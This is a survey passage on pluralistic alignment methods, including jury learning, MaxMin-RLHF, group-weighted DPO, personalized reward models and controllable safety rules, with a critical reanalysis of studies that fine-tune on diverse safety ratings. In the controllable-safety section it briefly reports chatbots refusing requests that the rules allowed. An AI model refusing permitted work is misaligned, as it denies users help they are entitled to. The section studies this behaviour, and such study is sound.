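Gordon and colleagues' jury learning system lets the developer decide whose predicted judgments count. It adapts methods from recommender systems, which use the tastes of similar people to predict whether someone will like a film. The system predicts a person's rating of a text from the text itself and the person's identity and recorded traits. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity by 17,280 people, most of whom had rated only 20 comments.

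The developer specifies the traits of a jury's members, for example six women and six men. The program draws matching raters at random, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median result. It also shows how often the juries reached different verdicts, and can search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the decision.

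The table shows the average error in predicting an individual's rating on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Information about the rater | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 |
| Traits such as race, gender and politics | 0.81 |
| Traits and the rater's identity | 0.61 |

Traits account for less than a third of the improvement. Some of the rest probably comes from raters' scoring habits, since Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which just shifting predictions up or down for each rater made them much more accurate. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 with a single prediction for everyone to 0.65 with the new system. For Asian raters it fell from 0.83 to 0.62, so the gap between the two groups nearly closed.

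In the fasting example, a jury of 12 could score both answers. If four seats go to people who have had an eating disorder, the two answers tie on average score, and with five the careful answer wins. If the jurors voted instead, the careful answer would win only if at least seven seats went to this group. The developer must therefore choose whether to average scores or count votes, as well as who sits on the jury.

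When online moderators designed juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the training data implied. But a seat can only go to someone whose ratings are in the data, and only 54 of the 11,262 raters in the test set were Hispanic conservative men. The system does not fill a seat if too few raters match it. This prevents one or two people from representing a whole group, but it also leaves that group without a seat.

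A jury's makeup can also change with the subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women's issues. Someone has to decide which subjects concern which groups, and a developer who wants a particular verdict could choose a jury that will give it. Both jury learning and the one-output-per-rater classifier require data showing which ratings came from the same person, but neither requires information about the user. Their tests covered hate speech and toxic comments, which are related to chatbot safety but don't involve judging a chatbot's reply.

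### Training for the worst-off group

Other methods set the weights automatically by training the chatbot for whichever group it currently serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a proof that one reward model cannot represent groups with opposed preferences.

In the fasting example, a reward model trained on everyone's preference pairs predicts a 70% chance that a rater prefers the full answer. That is 30 points too low for the larger group, who all prefer it, and 70 points too high for the smaller group, none of whom do. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the reward model's error for a group is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. This minimum error is largest for small groups with unusual preferences. The researchers derive a similar bound for a chatbot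 trained on the reward model's scores.

What they call an impossibility result applies only to a reward model that has no information about the rater's group. Even then, a single reply can still serve both groups fairly well, as the careful answer does.

Their own method looks for such replies. It gives each group a reward model and trains the chatbot π to

maximise: minimum over groups u of Fᵤ(π), minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

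Fᵤ(π) is the average score that group *u*'s reward model gives to the chatbot's replies. The second term is the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model π₀.

The developer must know how many groups to look for and which choices came from the same rater, but doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. To train the chatbot, the algorithm calculates each group's average score, picks the group with the lowest, and makes one reinforcement learning update to raise that group's score.

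In the fasting example, the smaller group has the lower score whatever mixture of the two answers the chatbot gives. Even if the chatbot always gives the careful answer, the smaller group's score is 0.6 and the larger group's is 0.7. Every update would therefore favour the smaller group, and the chatbot would learn to give everyone the careful answer.

In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive text and 20% favoured short text. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. These aims are easy to combine, unlike those of people who want calorie limits and people who never want to see them.

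In the larger experiment, GPT-4 imitated 40 raters in each group. When one group's raters outnumbered the other's ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained chatbot to its starting version when judging by each group's preferences.

| Pair of groups | One reward model, ratio 10:1 | One reward model, ratio 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
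| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 55.1% and 45.1% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
| Second | 54.0% and 46.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
| Third | 56.0% and 45.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

Chakraborty and colleagues emphasise the improvement over models trained on lopsided data, but the 1:1 models are a fairer comparison because the MaxMin models also seem to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. The second group gained 8, 2 and 3 percentage points with MaxMin compared with the 1:1 models. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could be due to chance, although all three favour MaxMin and the first group did not lose. None of the experiments concerned safety.

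The method also has to compare scores from different reward models, but preference pairs don't fix a reward model's zero point. Adding 10 to every score from one group's reward model wouldn't change the choices it predicts, but could change which group looks worst off. The developer therefore has to put the scores on a common scale first.

### Giving more weight to groups with higher loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to DPO. They aim to

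minimise over π: maximum over groups g of L(π, D_g)

L is the DPO loss and D_g is the set of preference pairs from group *g*. After each pair, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by a number that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. The new weight determines how strongly the pair changes the chatbot. A further correction stops groups with few pairs from being neglected.

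If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, ten updates with a step size of 0.1 would change the weights to 27% and 73%, ignoring the correction for group size. In practice, the second group's loss should fall as its weight rises, which slows the change.

The prompt also includes the user's group, so the chatbot can learn to give each group a different reply. In the fasting example, it could give the full answer to the larger group and the careful answer to the smaller one. The weights then determine how strongly training emphasizes each group's preference. However, someone has to tell the chatbot which group a user belongs to, and few people would want to disclose an eating disorder before asking a question.

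Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and replaced the DPO loss with the one from Identity Preference Optimization. Compared with the same training without group weights, their version lowered the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. They concede that the method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

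For each question, the researchers treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred reply and another answer, chosen at random, as the rejected one. The method kept countries from being outvoted by other countries, but the researchers had already removed disagreement within each country when they built the training data. The questions covered subjects such as politics, religion and technology, and the researchers did not test safety.

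### When a small group decides for everyone

A worst-group rule ignores group size. If only 1% of users had an eating disorder, the full answer would be worth 0.99 on average and the careful one 0.70, but the rule would still choose the careful answer.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest balancing the worst group's result against the average. For example, a developer could score each reply as 80% of its average worth plus 20% of its worth to the worst-off group:

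| Size of the smaller group | Full answer | Careful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.68 |

This rule protects the group when it makes up 30% of users but not when it makes up 1%. A developer might accept that result if a worth of 0 means that the full answer merely annoys people, but not if it means that the answer could contribute to someone's death.

Rules that protect the worst-off group are also sensitive to noise. Sorting about 100 raters by three age bands, four ethnic groups and two genders would leave roughly four people in each of 24 groups. Suppose the groups do not differ, and 40% of people in each would object to a reply. There would still be a 46% chance that all the raters in at least one group objected, and a worst-group rule would then change the training because of a chance result.

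Careless raters cause a similar problem in Ramesh and colleagues' method. If a group's raters choose at random, the chatbot's loss on new choices by that group cannot fall below about 0.69, the loss from always predicting 50%. Once the other groups' losses fall below this level, the method keeps shifting weight to the careless group, even though its choices contain nothing to learn.

### Inferring what each user prefers

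In the fasting example, giving each person the reply that suits them produces the highest average. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this without asking people for demographic traits. The system summarises a few of a person's past choices between replies as a list of numbers, *z*, which the reward model uses to score new replies for that person.

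Training maximises

E[log P(choice | two replies, z)] − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term is larger when the reward model gives a high probability to the person's actual choices. The second term is a penalty, where q is the range of values of *z* that fit the person's past choices and p is a standard range used for everyone. It discourages the system from storing details in *z* that don't help predict choices. Training requires several choices from each rater, and the system later needs a few from each user.

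Poddar and colleagues tested the reward models on simulated people who each cared about one quality of a reply. With two types of person, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, an ordinary reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 50% of choices correctly and theirs predicted 75%. With four types, the scores were 53% and 61%. The researchers had removed pairs on which all the simulated people agreed, so the ordinary model had little chance of doing better than random guessing. Real users agree more often and rarely care about only one quality.

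They also found that reward models for different values of *z* had very different scales. To correct this, they replaced each raw score with the average probability that the person would prefer the reply to others in the data. Every score then falls between 0 and 1, which could also help a method that compares groups. The scores still don't measure how much a reply matters to someone. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved how many each user had to answer. The language experiments did not train a chatbot with these rewards or test safety.

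Mistakes about the user can be harmful when the subject is safety. Suppose the system identifies a user's group correctly 90% of the time in the fasting example. The larger group would get an average worth of 0.97, and the smaller group 0.54. The overall average would be 0.84, compared with 0.67 if everyone got the careful answer. But the smaller group would get less than the 0.60 it would get under that rule, because the system would give a tenth of its members the full answer. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the careful answer unless the evidence about a user is strong.

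### Stereotypes in place of preferences

When a system has no past choices to use, it may rely on a description of the user. Among the newer methods Wu and Bodhwani review, PAL infers hidden types of preference from feedback, while DVMap links demographic traits to values. PlurVA-LLM adapts answers to Chinese, Indonesian or Sri Lankan settings, and SPICA puts examples of a group's preferences in the prompt. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a hidden type may predict choices well without corresponding to any real community, and that a country or demographic label does not explain why a person holds a view.

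Wu and Bodhwani propose checking whether a description moves the model's answers closer to those of real people. Suppose 60% of a religious group objects to a joke. The model predicts 50% without a description and 95% when told the group's religion, so its error grows from 10 points to 35. A test that checks only whether the answer changed would count this stereotype as a success. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing questions on which groups hardly differ, because a description should barely change a good model's answers to them.

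*Modular Pluralism* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) tries to ground a group's views in the group's own writing. The researchers trained six small language models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each of these community models comments on the user's question, and a larger chatbot uses the comments in one of three ways. It can summarise them all for an Overton reply or select the comment closest to a requested perspective. To match a population, it predicts answers separately with each comment and averages the predictions, weighted by community size.

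The developer can add a missing community by training another small model, without retraining the large chatbot. The method needs text from each community but no ratings. To steer a reply, it also needs a description of the perspective the user wants.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the system could pick the most common answer that a particular group gave in US opinion surveys. With ChatGPT as the large model, average accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.4%, so the system was still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points for groups defined by political party, but by only 1.3 points for religious groups. This difference is to be expected, since the community models were trained on political writing, and it suggests that the choice of communities determines which groups benefit.

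The system did better at covering different values in one reply. Five people compared its replies with those of ChatGPT alone and of ChatGPT told to reflect diverse perspectives, and more often judged the system's replies more pluralistic. But covering every view can make a reply to a safety question unsafe for some people. A reply that gives both the full and the careful answer about fasting still contains the calorie limits that could harm the smaller group.

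Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every community model has equal weight, a developer who splits one community into two increases that community's influence, even though no one's opinion has changed. Weighting communities by population avoids this only if they don't overlap and together include everyone.

Later work has extended these tests to health, where disagreements about values are closer to questions of safety. *VITAL* (2025) introduces 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions about health, and uses them to compare Modular Pluralism with simpler methods in eight language models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) bases its perspectives on roles instead of political communities. Roles seem to fit medical questions better, but a doctor's reply may reflect professional duties rather than personal preferences.

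*VISPA* (2026) selects relevant values automatically and uses the same health and opinion tests. Its steerability test checks whether a reply reflects the value the user asked for. The test is useful when a user names a value such as privacy, but it doesn't show whether people who hold that value would agree with the reply.

### Safety rules given at the time of use

A developer can also let an organisation state its own safety rules, instead of inferring them from raters or users. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which the organisation writes a description of what the chatbot may and may not say. The chatbot's provider reviews the description and adds it to the instructions the chatbot receives before each conversation. Ordinary users can't change it. An eating disorder clinic could forbid the chatbot from suggesting calorie limits,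 while a sports science department could allow it.

The rules can be detailed. One used in testing, for a game company, allowed blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Chatbots at the time often followed such rules poorly. Some refused requests the rules allowed, while others ignored the restrictions.

To train a chatbot to follow varied rules, the researchers started with prompts from BeaverTails and WildGuard and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. They combined each prompt with rules that allowed different sets of risks, so the same prompt was sometimes acceptable and sometimes not. Language models wrote several replies, and an AI judge recorded which risks each one contained. Every reply then received penalties:

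- a small one for each risk that the rules allowed
- a medium one for failing to address the request
- a large one for each risk that the rules forbade

In each preference pair, the better reply contained no forbidden risk and the worse one had a higher total penalty. The small penalty taught the chatbot not to add violence just because the rules allowed it. The researchers trained the chatbot on the better replies and then used DPO on about 122,000 pairs.

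The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and made the score negative if the reply broke the rules. A refusal scored 0. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, as judged by GPT-4o. The new kinds of rule covered weapons, drugs and sexual content, which they had left out of the training rules.

| Rules and method | Average score | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but against the rules |
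| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar rules, with five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Familiar rules, after training | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| New kinds of rule, with five examples in the prompt | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| New kinds of rule, after training | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training made the chatbot much more useful under both sets of rules, but it also made forbidden replies almost three times as common. The average score doesn't show this increase because a helpful reply within the rules cancels out an equally helpful one that breaks them.

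The same problem affects the human evaluation, which used 200 prompts and five realistic sets of rules. The trained chatbot scored 0.597, with 8% of its replies helpful but against the rules. A system in which people removed every forbidden reply scored 0.580. If the penalty for a forbidden reply had been twice the reward for a good one, that system would probably have scored higher. A developer who uses this method for dangerous subjects would need a heavier penalty or a separate filter. When the researchers had the trained chatbot check its own replies and block those it classified as unsafe, forbidden replies under the familiar rules fell from 5.2% to 3.0%, but its average score fell from 0.408 to 0.368.

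This is the only chatbot training method here that its creators tested directly on safety. It needs no information about individual raters or users, and its training did not use diverse human judgments. The people who write and approve the rules decide for everyone who uses the service, including those who disagree with them.

They can also build a stereotype into the rules. One set, for a book publisher in "the Arab and Islamic regions", prohibited alcoholic drinks. Asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, the trained chatbot wrote about a bar serving juice, coffee and tea, and said that alcohol is prohibited in those regions. The story followed the publisher's rule, but the claim about the regions was false, since people can legally buy alcohol in Lebanon, Egypt and Turkey.

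## Does fine-tuning on diverse ratings produce better models?

Most experiments on diverse ratings have used classifiers, reward models or simulated people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained each of seven small language models in several ways on the same safety ratings, collected from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, and compared the replies. They report that training on every rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on majority labels.

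### The people and their ratings

The researchers took prompts that mention gender from collections used to test chatbots for harm and bias. One is a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. They generated replies with a chatbot that had no safety filtering, sometimes instructing it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant saw five replies chosen at random from about 1,760 and rated each for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, of which only 5,475 were for toxicity, an average of 3.1 per reply.

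Raters answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On average across the five qualities, they did not all choose the same point for 85% of the replies. This figure overstates how seriously they disagreed because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers. Within the groups the researchers examined, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, well above the typical figures for DICES-350.

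Men gave lower toxicity ratings than women. Ali and colleagues report the gap as 18%, which is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of agreeing that a reply was toxic, an otherwise similar man would have about a 45% chance. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to call replies sensitive and emotionally aware, as were Black raters compared with White raters. Neither political leaning nor ethnicity clearly affected toxicity ratings, and Germans and Americans did not clearly differ on any of the five qualities. Seven of the 70 differences in the researchers' regressions were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce three or four. The clearest ones, such as Black raters' higher ratings for sensitivity, are unlikely to be due to chance.

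### Five rules for handling disagreement

The seven models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and all were "uncensored" versions with little or no safety training. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train the models on pairs of replies, treating the reply with the better rating as the preferred one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored each trained model's replies from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic).

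The table shows how far the models' average score fell from its level before training. The paper does not give the number of training pairs for each rule, so the number of labels is derived from the survey figures.

| Rule | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
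| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous replies only | About 260 | −0.039 |

The 53% is the difference between 0.242 and 0.158, divided by 0.158. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that inclusive methods make models safer. Their results show that discarding ratings can make a model worse, but the five rules differ in ways other than how much disagreement they preserve.

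### Other explanations for the 53%

Keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as taking the most common one. If the models all made the same number of passes through their data, training on every rating probably also meant more updates. The unanimous rule, by contrast, leaves only about 260 replies. A training pair needs two replies to the same prompt, so there may have been very few pairs. A model trained on 260 replies chosen at random might have improved just as little.

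Averaging the ratings gives one label per reply, as majority voting does, but it achieved about 85% of the extra reduction that came from keeping every rating. The number of labels therefore cannot explain all of the advantage over majority labels. Because an average does not show how far people disagreed, most of that advantage also did not depend on showing the models that raters were divided.

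The majority rule was also unusually weak in this experiment. On a five-point scale, three raters can easily choose three different answers. If the five answers had probabilities of 45%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 5%, three raters would all differ about 30% of the time, and two raters would differ 69% of the time. The researchers broke such ties at random, so many "majority" labels were really one person's rating. This would explain why the most common rating did hardly better than a single rater's. Suppose three people rate a reply's toxicity as 1, 4 and 5. A random tie-break would label it 1 a third of the time, whereas the middle rating would always be 4. The researchers did not test the middle rating, which would have been a fairer comparison.

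Random error could produce a similar ranking of the rules even if all the raters shared the same values. Each person rated five replies from the whole pool, so different people almost always rated the two replies in a training pair. A strict person may give the milder reply a worse rating than a lenient person gives the nastier one, and the pair then trains the model to prefer the nastier reply. Averaging three independent ratings reduces this random variation by about 42%. Keeping every rating lets the errors cancel out over many pairs, but using a single rating does not.

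The effect of the rating scale is similarly ambiguous. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the original five-point ratings, by 0.225 when the researchers converted them to three points, and by 0.198 with two points. They attribute the 22% advantage of five points over two to a finer scale carrying more information. But DPO uses only which reply is better, so a pair rated 1 and 5 has the same weight as a pair rated 2 and 3. A finer scale helps mainly by ranking replies that would otherwise be tied. If raters agree that one reply is toxic and strongly agree that another is, the five-point scale can yield a training pair, but the two-point scale can't. The two-point version also left out every neutral rating. The models trained on finer scales may therefore have had more pairs to learn from.

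The conversion does not show how people would have answered a yes-or-no question. The reported p-values are also puzzling. The five-point scale's advantage over the two-point scale (0.044) has a p-value of 0.0141, while its smaller advantage over the three-point scale (0.017) has a p-value of 0.0140, which the researchers call marginal. One of these p-values may be a misprint.

The researchers built one training set for each rule and used it for all seven models. Testing several models shows that a result does not depend on one model's quirks, but the result might still change with different raters or different random tie-breaks.

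### Did the models learn about toxicity in particular?

Training only on ratings of emotional awareness lowered the models' toxicity by about 0.146, as much as training on toxicity labels from one rater per reply and nearly as much as training on majority labels. Training on toxicity ratings raised the share of emotionally aware replies by 6.8 percentage points, which was not significantly different from the 8.3-point rise after training on emotional awareness ratings. The models may have learned a gentler style from either kind of rating. If so, much of the fall in toxicity had little to do with learning what particular people find toxic.

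Training on both kinds of ratings reduced toxicity by 0.159, less than training on toxicity ratings alone, so adding pairs about a different quality does not necessarily help. Changing the training algorithm made a larger difference than switching from majority labels to every rating. Training on the combined ratings with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method, reduced toxicity by only 0.020.

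### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues also trained models on one group's ratings at a time, using the same number of ratings from each of the two groups being compared. These comparisons avoid the difference in the number of ratings that complicates the 53% result.

| Groups compared | Quality | Difference between the trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
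| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant and suggest that the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour, though modestly. The gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings is less than half the gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority. The comparison also lacks a control, such as two models trained on different random halves of the women's ratings. If those models also differed by about 0.03, the result would be weak evidence that the raters' gender matters.

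The differences in emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Black raters rated replies higher for emotional awareness than White raters did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Higher ratings alone should not cause this, because adding a point to every rating leaves the order of the replies unchanged. Black raters may have ranked the replies differently. They may also have given more replies the same high rating, which would leave fewer usable pairs.

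GPT-4o-mini's judgment could also explain the difference in scores. Ali and colleagues describe higher scores for emotional awareness as improvements, but the scores only measure how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. If its ratings are closer to the views of White raters, a model trained on Black raters' preferences will score lower even if Black users find it more considerate. The researchers did not ask the rater groups to judge the finished models, so they could not tell these possibilities apart.

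### What the automatic scores leave out

To check GPT-4o-mini's scores, two human experts scored 50 replies and agreed with it 85% of the time on average. With so few replies, the true rate could plausibly be between 75% and 95%. Errors that affected all the models equally would not change the ranking of the five rules much. If GPT-4o-mini preferred a particular style, that would matter more, because models trained under different rules may have learned that style to different degrees.

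The researchers did not measure over-refusal either. A model that politely refused every prompt would get an almost perfect toxicity score. People had rated the original replies for helpfulness, but the researchers evaluated the trained models' replies only for toxicity and emotional awareness. A separate test of general knowledge is only weak evidence about over-refusal, because a model can know the right answer to a science question and still refuse a reasonable question about gender. On that test, keeping every rating did better than majority labels for four of the seven models and worse for the other three.

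The choice of models also limits how far the result generalizes. Fine-tuning can greatly reduce the toxicity of an uncensored model, but a commercial chatbot has already had extensive safety training. For the chatbot, diverse ratings would matter mainly in close cases, where raters disagree about whether a reply is offensive or a refusal is excessive. Prompts about gender also cover only a small part of safety, and the survey had too few Asian (69) and Hispanic (28) participants to reliably compare models trained on their ratings.

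### Equal-sized training sets for detecting sexism

Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026), in *RA-DPO*, ran an equal-size comparison, which the toxicity experiment lacks, but on a different task. They trained models to classify social media posts as sexist or not. In their main dataset, six people had judged each of 6,920 posts in English or Spanish. For each training post, the researchers made a preference pair in which the majority's answer was preferred over the opposite answer.

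The researchers ranked the 5,536 training pairs mainly by how much the raters agreed. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.821 whether it was trained on the top 30% or on all the pairs. Random subsets did about as well, which means that the task needed fewer pairs than the researchers had, not that clear-cut examples are the most valuable. GPT-4o scored 0.819 with the highest-ranked half of the pairs and 0.814 with a random half. Across five comparisons of equal-size subsets, with different models and datasets, no difference was significant, and the random subset scored slightly higher in two.

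Contested posts mattered more when data was scarce. With 554 pairs, a small Llama model scored 0.512 when trained on unanimous posts and 0.543 when trained on a random sample of all posts. The gap disappeared when the researchers ranked posts within each level of agreement, which preserved the original mix. Because the training sets were the same size, this supports a modest case for keeping contested posts. However, a small Qwen model showed almost no difference (0.528 against 0.533).

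Training GPT-4o only on posts that split the raters three to three lowered its score from 0.724 to 0.653. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable labels. Either label for such a post contradicts half the raters. The result is a good reason not to force a label onto an even split, but it does not show that a soft label of 50% would do harm.

The researchers also replaced each majority label with one randomly chosen rater's answer. In a random sample of 554 pairs, this changed 17% of the labels but lowered F1 by only 1.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. As in the toxicity experiment, majority voting had little advantage over asking one person.

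Soft labels brought no clear benefit. Qwen's F1 was 0.583 with soft labels and 0.580 with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's ordinary fine-tuning failed because of a formatting problem, so its results can't be compared fairly. F1 also doesn't measure how well a model predicts the split among raters.

In a simple control, adjusting the cut-off between "sexist" and "not sexist" raised the untrained Llama model's score to 0.604, slightly above the 0.596 it reached after DPO on all the pairs. The equivalent check for a chatbot would be to tell the untrained model to be polite and see how much of the improvement from fine-tuning remains.

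Wang and colleagues found rater agreement more useful for deciding when a model should leave a post to a human moderator. Their version of GPT-4o classified 82.8% of all test posts correctly, and 96.2% of the half that scored highest on a combination of rater agreement and the model's confidence. But a platform would not have six ratings of a new post, and when agreement was predicted from the text instead, accuracy on the selected half was 88.7%. An ordinary fine-tuned GPT-4o, using only its own confidence to select posts, reached 95.1%.

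### Steering a model with 50 examples

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, changed a model's answers without fine-tuning it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates the model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. They ran the model on each example with and without a written comment from a particular perspective, then averaged the differences:

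steering vector = (1/N) × Σ [enc(activity with the comment) − enc(activity without it)]

Here, N is the number of examples and enc is the autoencoder's translation. Adding the vector while the model answers a new question pushes the model's activity in the same direction. Fifty examples worked as well as 150.

The researchers tested this on opinion surveys from many countries. The table shows the distance between the model's answers and people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. It also shows the model's score out of 100 for identifying the most common answer.

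| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: distance | Llama: top answer | Gemma 2 9B: distance | Gemma: top answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 0.345 | 36.9 | 0.414 | 27.9 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 0.347 | 12.8 | 0.290 | 1.2 |
| Steering with 50 examples | 0.291 | 40.5 | 0.289 | 42.4 |
| Comments for every question | 0.245 | 47.9 | 0.239 | 46.2 |

Steering helped both models, but less than giving them comments on every question did. The results also show that distance alone is not enough to evaluate a model. Three examples in the prompt lowered Gemma's distance as far as steering did, but Gemma then almost never identified the most common answer.

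A language model wrote the comments for this test, so the improvement does not show that 50 comments from real people would work as well. Results on safety-related tasks were mixed. For hate speech under legal definitions, steering raised Llama's F1 score for detecting violations from 15.3 to 30.4, but including three examples in the prompt raised it to 33.0. Steering lowered Gemma's score from 36.8 to 21.4. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that steering does not improve a model's understanding of the task and produces more nonsensical replies.

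The PlurVA-LLM shared task, a 2026 competition, focused on adapting models to different countries' values. Wu and Bodhwani cite an entry that combined fine-tuning in several languages with adjusted decision thresholds. Matching a country's values is a different goal from representing disagreement within that country, so success at one would not show success at the other.

### Four meanings of "better"

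These experiments measure different things, and a model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another.

| Meaning of "better" | Suitable measurement | Tests so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less toxic replies | Toxicity and over-refusal on new prompts | Ali and colleagues measured toxicity only |
| Closer match to the spread of ratings | Predicted and actual shares on new items | Mostly classifiers and opinion surveys |
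| Smaller gaps between groups | Each group's judgments of the same model | Mostly simulated raters and surveys |
| Approval by the people concerned | New raters compare replies without knowing how each model was trained | Very few, all small |

A model that refuses everything is not toxic, but few people would approve of it. A model that matches the spread of opinion will sometimes give replies that a minority finds offensive. Closing the gap in approval between groups can also leave both groups less satisfied, for example if a change lowers approval of a chatbot from 90% in one group and 70% in another to 65% in both.

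A model can also match the overall result closely while making large errors about groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model reverses the preferences of two equally large groups and still matches the total exactly.

To learn whether people approve of a fine-tuned model, researchers have to ask them about it. In *Fine-Tuning as Repair?*, Dal Molin and Rowe fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset created with 65 participants, then had another 19 people interact with the model and evaluate it for gender bias. They present the work as a proof of concept. Nineteen people are enough to reveal some problems but too few to compare the views of several groups.

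### An experiment that would isolate diversity

A decisive experiment would start with one set of preference pairs and at least 20 raters per pair, since Kohli found that models need 20 to 50 ratings per item to learn which items are contested. Every rater would see both replies in a pair, so that a strict person's rating of one reply is never compared with a lenient person's rating of the other. The researchers would then train copies of the same chatbot under five conditions.

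| Training data | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Majority label, used once per pair | Standard practice |
| Majority label, repeated once for every rating | Measures the effect of extra training |
| Every individual rating | Keeps the real split |
| Every rating, with the splits shuffled among pairs | Keeps the amount of disagreement but attaches it to the wrong pairs |
| The same number of ratings, all from one rater group | Measures the effect of who the raters are |

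If repeating the majority label works as well as using every rating, the benefit comes from extra training. In the shuffled condition, each pair would keep its majority winner but take its vote split from another pair, so a pair that split 12 to 8 might receive a 20-to-0 split. If this works as well as the real splits, the benefit comes from making the model less confident in general rather than from information about which replies divide people.

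The starting chatbot should already have ordinary safety training, and the researchers should compare the results with those of the same chatbot when it is told to be polite. They would also need to repeat the training with new random samples of raters, because one unusual sample could produce a difference that looks like an effect of diversity.

New raters from each group would then judge the replies, including replies to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. As a further test, researchers could train one model on women's ratings and another on men's. If women prefer the model trained on women's ratings and men prefer the other, the models have learned something specific to each group. If both groups prefer the same model, one set of ratings was probably just more useful.

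Such an experiment would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 60% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,470 independent judgments of each model from each group. Five models and four groups would require about 29,400 judgments, slightly more than the 27,375 ratings that Ali and colleagues collected. The total would be higher if each person judged several replies.

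## Can models or smaller samples stand in for a large, diverse group of raters?

A single experiment may be able to afford 20 raters per item, but a full training set has many more items. *Whose View of Safety?* presents DIVE, an image dataset whose raters each received $22.50 for judging about 50 images and their prompts, or 45 cents per rating. At that price, 100 ratings for each of 100,000 items would cost $4.5 million. The raters took 37 minutes on average, so at the same pace the work would take about 123,000 hours, much of it spent on disturbing material.

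A developer with less money can choose more carefully who rates which item. They can also use language models as surrogate raters, which predict how a person or group would rate an item.

### What a small random panel misses

Suppose a group makes up 10% of available raters. If an item gets five randomly chosen raters, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Raters per item | Chance of no one from the group | Chance of exactly one |
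| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 73% | 24% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 35% | 39% |
| 20 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 | 4% | 14% |

Members of the group would make up at least three of the five raters on fewer than 1% of items, so majority labels would almost never reflect a view that only they hold. Soft labels are less affected, because the errors of small panels average out over many similar items. For a rare kind of reply, such as a joke about a small religion, there may be too few similar items for the errors to average out.

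The DIVE researchers simulated the effect by repeatedly drawing five real ratings of an image from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set. Among 450 images chosen for possible bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each usually flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% or 6%) that the other raters passed as safe.

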